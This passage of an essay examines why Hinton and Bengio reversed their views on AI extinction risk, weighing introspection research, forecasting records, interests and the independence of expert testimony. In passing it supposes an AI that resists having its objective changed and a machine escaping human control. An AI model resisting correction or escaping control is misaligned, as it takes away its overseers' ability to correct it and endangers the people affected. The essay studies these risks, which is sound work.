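This may also explain Ng's position. While human-level AI seemed very distant, researchers could dismiss the danger for that reason alone, without saying much about control. Hinton and Ng could then give the public similar advice while disagreeing about whether people could control such AI. Faster progress exposed the disagreement. Hinton had said in 2015 that he doubted people could control more intelligent machines, whereas Ng had said he saw no realistic path from existing software to a threat to humanity.

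A reader in 2019 might therefore have guessed which of the four men would become alarmed from what each said about control, ignoring what he said about dates. But such a pattern is easy to find afterwards among four people, and Bengio's record is less clear than Hinton's, because in 2019 Bengio still thought it reasonable to expect that people would handle misalignment.

### How a book could have a delayed effect

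A book that raises the second factor can have little effect for years and a large effect later. Suppose, for example, that reading *Human Compatible* raises a researcher's second factor from 2 percent to 10 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives | Concern with a median arrival 100 years away | Concern with a 90 percent chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (has not read the book) | 0.26 percent | 1.8 percent |
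| 10 percent (has read the book) | 1.3 percent | 9 percent |

While the timeline is long, the book adds about one percentage point, and the researcher might reasonably say it changed nothing important. Once the timeline shortens, the book makes a 7.2-point difference, but the researcher will probably credit the language model because it changed most recently. Since the two factors multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

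Bengio's history partly fits this. By his account, Russell's book made him doubt that control would be easy, years before he acted on the doubt. But he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable only after he read more about AI safety in the spring of 2023, and that later reading may have caused most of the change that seems due to the book.

Hinton's history shows that a researcher could already know the argument without having read a book about it. Hinton may have learned it from Bostrom in person or from colleagues, or worked it out by thinking about how rarely the less intelligent control the more intelligent.

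The best evidence of a delayed effect would be a survey in which the same researchers estimated both factors every year, starting before 2019. If a book had a delayed effect, its readers' estimates of the second factor would have risen soon after they read it, while their overall concern hardly changed. Their concern would then have jumped when ChatGPT shortened their timelines, even if their estimates of the second factor stayed the same. Etzioni's poll and Walsh's survey can't show this because Etzioni and Walsh asked only about dates.

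Another useful comparison would be between researchers who had read such a book before ChatGPT and researchers who hadn't, but who had similar timelines and were equally surprised by it. If the books had an effect, the readers should have become more worried than the others. But people who are already worried are more likely to read a book about the danger, so a fair test would assign the reading at random. It is too late to do that for ChatGPT, but researchers could still do it before the next big surprise.

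Private notes or emails might settle the question in Bengio's case. If they showed that he returned to Russell's argument early in 2023, before he did the new reading, they would support the view that the argument had a delayed effect on him.

### Can people tell what changed their minds?

Hinton and Bengio gave most of their explanations in May 2023 or later, after they had changed their minds. Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably explain their own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what influenced their judgments, so they name whatever seems a plausible cause.

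One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Those who got stuck saw him casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had thought of this. Some had first seen a different hint that Maier knew to be useless, and all of them credited that one instead.

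Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which women judged a job applicant from a long file. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. The women's explanations of how these details had affected their judgment of her intelligence were almost perfectly accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between their reports and the true effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. People who had not read the file, and only guessed how such details would affect someone, were about as accurate for both judgments.

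On this view, an accurate explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is better than an outsider's guess. Most outsiders in 2023 would have guessed that ChatGPT had alarmed an AI researcher, so Bengio's saying that it alarmed him is little evidence of self-knowledge. Hinton's account is more informative, because few people would have guessed that his work on low-power analog chips helped change his mind. His December 2022 paper confirms that he was thinking about the difference between analog and digital hardware before he began to warn people.

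Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves most accurately when the true cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Language models were a noticeable and plausible cause, but Bengio could also have named a book, a grandchild or his students. Such explanations also tend to become less accurate with time, and he wrote his essay about nine months after ChatGPT came out.

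More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of experiments in which people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot. The participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between their reports and the weights revealed by their choices was 0.80 or more for homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all the choices were less accurate than the people who had made them.

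So people can know a lot about why they chose something. But Morris and colleagues tested simple choices that participants had just made, with every attribute listed in a table. Bengio changed his view of his life's work over several months, without a list of the influences on him.

The doubts also apply mainly to what people say about the causes of their beliefs. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson questioned people's reports of why they think something much more than their reports of what they think. Bengio's account is therefore good evidence that in August 2023 he expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, but weaker evidence of why he expected it.

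### Remembering an earlier opinion

People also misremember what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. Later, the students met in small groups that shared an opinion, and a student working for the experimenters argued against it. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and on average they remembered having opposed it from the start. None of them reported that the discussion had changed their position.

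Reading can have a similar effect. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), undergraduates first said whether they thought spanking was an effective way to discipline children. In the first of two experiments, 128 of them returned 7 to 11 weeks later and read a text that argued for one side. Those who read a text against their own view were more likely to change it. When they tried to recall their original belief, they tended to place it too close to their new one.

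These findings weaken the case for ruling out books and colleagues just because Hinton and Bengio gave them little credit. If *Human Compatible* changed Bengio's view of control, he might later have remembered his earlier view as more doubtful than it was, and so underestimated the book's influence. Friends and students could also have influenced both men without their noticing.

The bias makes people underestimate how much their views have changed, so it doesn't suggest that the reversals are imaginary. Hinton and Bengio both said that their views had changed a great deal, and their 2018 interviews support this.

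Hinton may have made the opposite mistake. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", but in 2015 he told a reporter he doubted that people could control AI. Wolfe and Williams describe the psychologist Michael Ross's theory that people infer their earlier opinion from their present one and from a belief about how much they have changed. Someone who sees himself as a convert might therefore exaggerate how much his opinion changed. Another of Hinton's memories is better supported. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had thought brains were better than the systems he built, and in 2018 he did hope that researchers could learn from whatever the brain uses instead of backpropagation.

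Statements Hinton and Bengio made at the time establish the outline of both reversals. For Hinton, these are his 2015 conversation with Bostrom, his 2018 interview, the paper on analog hardware, his answer to CBS News in March 2023 and the email to Grosse, which Grosse described only later. For Bengio, they are his 2018 interview, his endorsement of Russell's book, the Facebook debate and the letter he signed in March 2023.

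The evidence for what caused the reversals depends much more on memory. After changing their minds, Hinton recalled the effect of PaLM's joke, and Bengio recalled his first reaction to ChatGPT, his old timeline of "decades to centuries" and the order in which he read about safety. Even without these memories, the 2018 interviews make it believable that language models played a role, because both men had said in advance what they thought would be hard for AI. No similar record shows how much the book was still affecting Bengio in early 2023, so his low estimate of its influence is the least reliable part of his account.

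## How much do the reversals tell us about the risk itself?

The reversals give a layperson some reason to take the danger more seriously, but they don't show how large it is. Hinton and Bengio had to admit an awkward mistake, so their worry is probably sincere. However, they drew on much of the same evidence, so their reversals count for less than two independent judgments would. Hinton also has a poor forecasting record, and LeCun and Ng saw the same language models without becoming alarmed.

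### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who can't judge a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. their credentials and their standing among other experts
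4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, casts doubt on whether judging experts in this way reliably leads laypeople to better-justified beliefs. The doubt is fair here, because some of the five kinds of evidence don't separate the two camps. Credentials, for example, hardly distinguish them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but for research on neural networks, not for judging their dangers.

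Arguments help a little more. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of Russell's coffee robot, but it takes a specialist to say whether training would produce a machine that behaves like it. When laypeople can't follow an argument, Goldman suggests looking at which expert answers the other's objections, though he warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show practice at debating. Bengio does fairly well on this test, since he has published replies to a long list of objections and concedes parts of some. In 2019 LeCun didn't explain why a powerful machine would let people change its objective. But Russell left some of LeCun's points unanswered too, and Bengio may have spent more time on the subject.

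Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and check. A layperson can therefore find out who tends to be right without learning astronomy. Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction this way, because no one would be left if it came true. The best substitute is to look at how the same people's other predictions have turned out.

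### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Hinton's most famous forecast was that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. At a conference in Toronto on 24 November 2016, he called this "completely obvious" and said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. In *Should I have become a radiologist?*, Kawthalkar recalls being a third-year trainee at the time, when few people in radiology took AI seriously.

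Hinton gave his prediction that radiologists would become obsolete ten years at most to come true, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Those ten years ended in November 2026, and the United States is short of radiologists. Their number has grown by about 10 percent since he spoke, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, found that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent.

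Hinton was partly right about the technology. CheXNet, a program released in 2017, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, explains why hospitals still needed radiologists. Most of these programs look for a single condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Regulators and malpractice insurers usually want a doctor to check the result. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Doctors also order more scans when scans become faster.

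Hinton told Lohr in an email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That account is too generous to his forecast. If he meant only image analysis, it didn't follow that people should stop training radiologists, who do much more than analyze images. He also told Lohr that within a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images, which is a reason to keep training radiologists.

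Hinton gave the wrong date for AI replacing radiologists, but he may still be right that it will. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment".

Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether neural networks could learn to read scans, but whether medical schools should stop training radiologists depended on much that he didn't know. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling at the time, and neither Bengio nor Richard Sutton, who were on stage with Hinton, objected. Later Gans and his co-authors looked at what radiologists do and found five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term.

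Hinton had predicted what would happen to radiologists from what a machine could do, without accounting for regulators, insurers or the rest of a radiologist's job. He makes a similar leap in his warnings about superintelligence, so a layperson should trust them less than his opinions about neural networks. But the obstacles that protected radiologists might not protect anyone from a dangerous machine, because a machine that had escaped human control, unlike a hospital, would not have to wait for regulators and insurers to approve.

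Hinton has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2018 he thought a machine that could hold a long conversation was at least ten years away, but within five years Bengio thought ChatGPT was essentially passing the Turing test. Hinton's record is a reason to distrust his dates, but it doesn't show that he always expects too much of AI.

### What the sceptics expected

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He suggested not worrying about long-term planning and high-level reasoning until machines could do what cats do. When Fridman asked about a test of general intelligence designed by the AI researcher François Chollet, LeCun said it was "not really relevant" in the short term.

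Machines instead learned high-level reasoning without first acquiring a cat's understanding of the physical world. ChatGPT appeared later the same year, and by October 2026, when LeCun said that AI only reproduces existing knowledge, he was making an exception for mathematics and software, which both require a lot of high-level reasoning.

LeCun's mistake was less clear-cut than Hinton's, because he gave no date and was mainly recommending an order of research. He was also right about some things. In the same interview, he said that nobody had really succeeded in getting machines to learn about the world by watching video. He expected this kind of learning to work, and The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* describes V-JEPA, a later Meta system that learned some basic physics from video and could identify physically impossible events.

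Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, made a mistake that is easier to check. He collected questions that GPT-2 answered badly and took its failures as proof that language models needed something more. *My Bet* describes an informal test of an advanced version of GPT-3 on the same questions. The test added similar new questions in case OpenAI had corrected the model's answers to the originals. Scott Alexander concluded in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later models. Marcus answered that the underlying problem remained.

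Marcus also claims LeCun as a convert. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he says LeCun accused him in 2019 of "fighting a rearguard battle" against language models, then adopted the same criticisms without citing him. Marcus is a rival who wants the credit, so his account warrants some caution. If it is accurate, LeCun became less impressed by language models during the same years that Hinton and Bengio became more impressed.

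Neither camp has a forecasting record good enough to settle the matter. Hinton expected hospitals to change much faster than they did, while LeCun and Marcus underestimated language models.

### Who has something to gain?

Interests can affect even careful research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference could arise without any researcher lying, since an interest can influence which questions people ask and which doubts they pursue.

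Ng's charge that companies profit from fear applies best to their employees. NDTV Profit mentions Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 he said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He may be sincere, but his employer is one of the companies Ng suspects of gaining from such statements.

The charge hardly applies to Hinton, who retired from Google at 75. He has invested in an AI company, but its founder, Aidan Gomez, dismisses talk of extinction. Bengio has more to gain, because governments fund his non-profit, LawZero, which would have more trouble raising money if people stopped worrying. He doesn't own LawZero, but he may still want it to grow. However, he founded it two years after he changed his mind, so its funding may give him a reason to keep his view but can't explain how he came to it.

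The sceptics have interests as well. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, which both teach people to work with AI, and he would lose business if governments severely restricted AI. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry. It will find investors and customers more easily if they agree with him that language models are a dead end. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "made up" in October, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use to train their models.

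LeCun also accuses many people in AI safety of having "an agenda to push". He told Forlini that he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of effort into AI risk. A cause can bias people, as money can, and Goldman warns that outsiders find it especially hard to detect a bias shared by a whole research community. But the people who build AI are also a community, with obvious reasons to think well of their work. Hinton and Bengio belonged to that community for decades before they began to warn about AI.

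Judged only by their interests, Hinton is the most credible of the four, and Bengio is somewhat more credible than Ng and LeCun. But the difference is too small to show who is right, because LeCun dismissed the danger before he founded AMI Labs, and Ng did so before he founded DeepLearning.AI.

### What an admission costs

People generally find testimony more credible when it hurts the witness. Hinton and Bengio had to say they had misjudged the consequences of their life's work. Bengio writes that it is difficult to accept having been wrong, "for ourselves and in the eyes of others".

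Such an admission is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be mistaken. It is also some evidence of the danger, because someone with a strong motive to reject a conclusion will usually want good reasons before accepting it. Hinton and Bengio both had such a motive, so they probably didn't change their minds carelessly.

Both men also gave up less by speaking out than it seems. Hinton was ready to retire, and both had already won the highest prize in their field. Their warnings then brought them a much larger audience, including governments and the world's press, which made up for some of what they lost, and perhaps all of it. They couldn't be sure of that attention when they first spoke out in 2023, so their original admissions are better evidence of sincerity than the many interviews they have given since.

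Fame doesn't favour only one side, either. Journalists also quote LeCun and Ng because they disagree with such well-known colleagues.

### Two witnesses or one?

Two experts who agree are more convincing than one only if the second would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence that the guru is right, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong.

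The effect is easy to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose a layperson starts with a 10 percent probability that AI is a serious and near danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. Hearing Hinton's warning multiplies the odds by

P(Hinton warns | the danger is real) / P(Hinton warns | it isn't).

Hearing Bengio's warning as well multiplies them by

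P(Bengio warns | Hinton warns and the danger is real) / P(Bengio warns | Hinton warns and it isn't).

If Bengio would repeat Hinton's warning 80 percent of the time whether Hinton is right or wrong, the second ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and his agreement doesn't change the odds. If he would repeat it 90 percent of the time when Hinton is right and 60 percent when Hinton is wrong, the ratio is 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, as is the table's assumption that Hinton's warning triples the odds.

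| What Bengio adds | Odds after both warnings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because he only repeats Hinton | 3 to 9 | 25 percent |
| Some checking of his own (a ratio of 1.5) | 4.5 to 9 | 33 percent |
| A fully independent judgment (a ratio of 3) | 9 to 9 | 50 percent |

Bengio's reversal was only partly independent of Hinton's. He took from Hinton the argument that digital machines would quickly surpass people, but he had signed the letter calling for a pause two months before he heard Hinton's talk, and he had his own reasons for changing his timeline. Even so, both men were reacting to much the same language models, and they had shared a belief in neural networks for decades. If the models' fluency misled one of them, it could easily have misled the other.

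Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. It might fail when a layperson doesn't know how far to trust Hinton, because learning that Bengio, who is well able to judge, found Hinton's argument convincing tells them something. But Bengio's agreement is a recommendation of Hinton, which is weaker evidence than a separate investigation.

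The same reasoning applies to LeCun and Ng. If each man's view were independent evidence that divided the odds by three, the two together would bring the layperson's estimate from 50 percent back to 10. But their views aren't fully independent either, since they opposed the pause together in 2023 and both compare AI safety to making aircraft safe.

A reversal can count for more than an ordinary opinion if the layperson had relied on the earlier view. Someone who cut the odds to a third of their original value on Hinton's 2018 advice must triple them to undo that, then triple them again for his warning, a ninefold increase. This is why the reversals felt so dramatic. But anyone who gave Hinton's reassurance too much weight in 2018 may be making the same mistake with his warning.

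### Precaution without agreement

Building a neural network takes different skills from predicting what people, companies and governments will do with it. Gans doubted in 2023 that society should leave philosophy and AI policy "to the AI innovators", and the radiology forecast supports his doubt. But the objection applies to Ng's reassurance as much as to Hinton's alarm. No other profession is better qualified, because, as Bengio points out, nobody can calculate what is safe without any experience of machines more intelligent than people.

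Bengio answers that governments can act before the experts agree. He borrows Allan Dafoe's point that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. Fermi was cautious as a scientist and Szilard as a decision-maker, so they could disagree about preparing for a nuclear chain reaction even if they agreed on how likely it was.

Bengio also recommends combining all the views that are consistent with facts and logic, including those one disagrees with. A layperson who gives equal weight to Hinton's lower figure for extinction, 10 percent, and Ng's, one in 10 million, gets an average of about 5 percent. If Hinton gets only a tenth of the weight, the result is still 1 percent. To get close to Ng's figure, a layperson would have to be almost certain that Hinton is wrong, and nothing in the two men's records justifies that certainty.

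This method is weak because anyone can raise the average by giving a very high estimate. It also doesn't show how much to give up for a precaution. Gans describes a model by the economist Chad Jones that weighs the wealth AI might create against the chance that it kills everyone. In some versions, people should keep developing AI for decades if the annual risk is 1 percent, but stop immediately if it is 2 percent. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of a million, so a layperson can't use them to tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk.

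The radiology forecast shows why the consequences of acting on a warning matter. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse. By Lohr's account, the Mayo Clinic took his warning seriously in a less drastic way. Its radiology leaders formed a group to study how AI might affect their work, then decided to invest in AI, and their department now has an AI team of 40 people. They benefited from preparing even though the forecast was wrong.

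Independent tests of AI systems are a less burdensome precaution than a long halt to development, so they need much less evidence to justify them. But the comparison with radiology is limited, because a hospital that had ignored Hinton in 2016 could have caught up later, whereas people who prepared too little for a dangerous superintelligence might not get a second chance.
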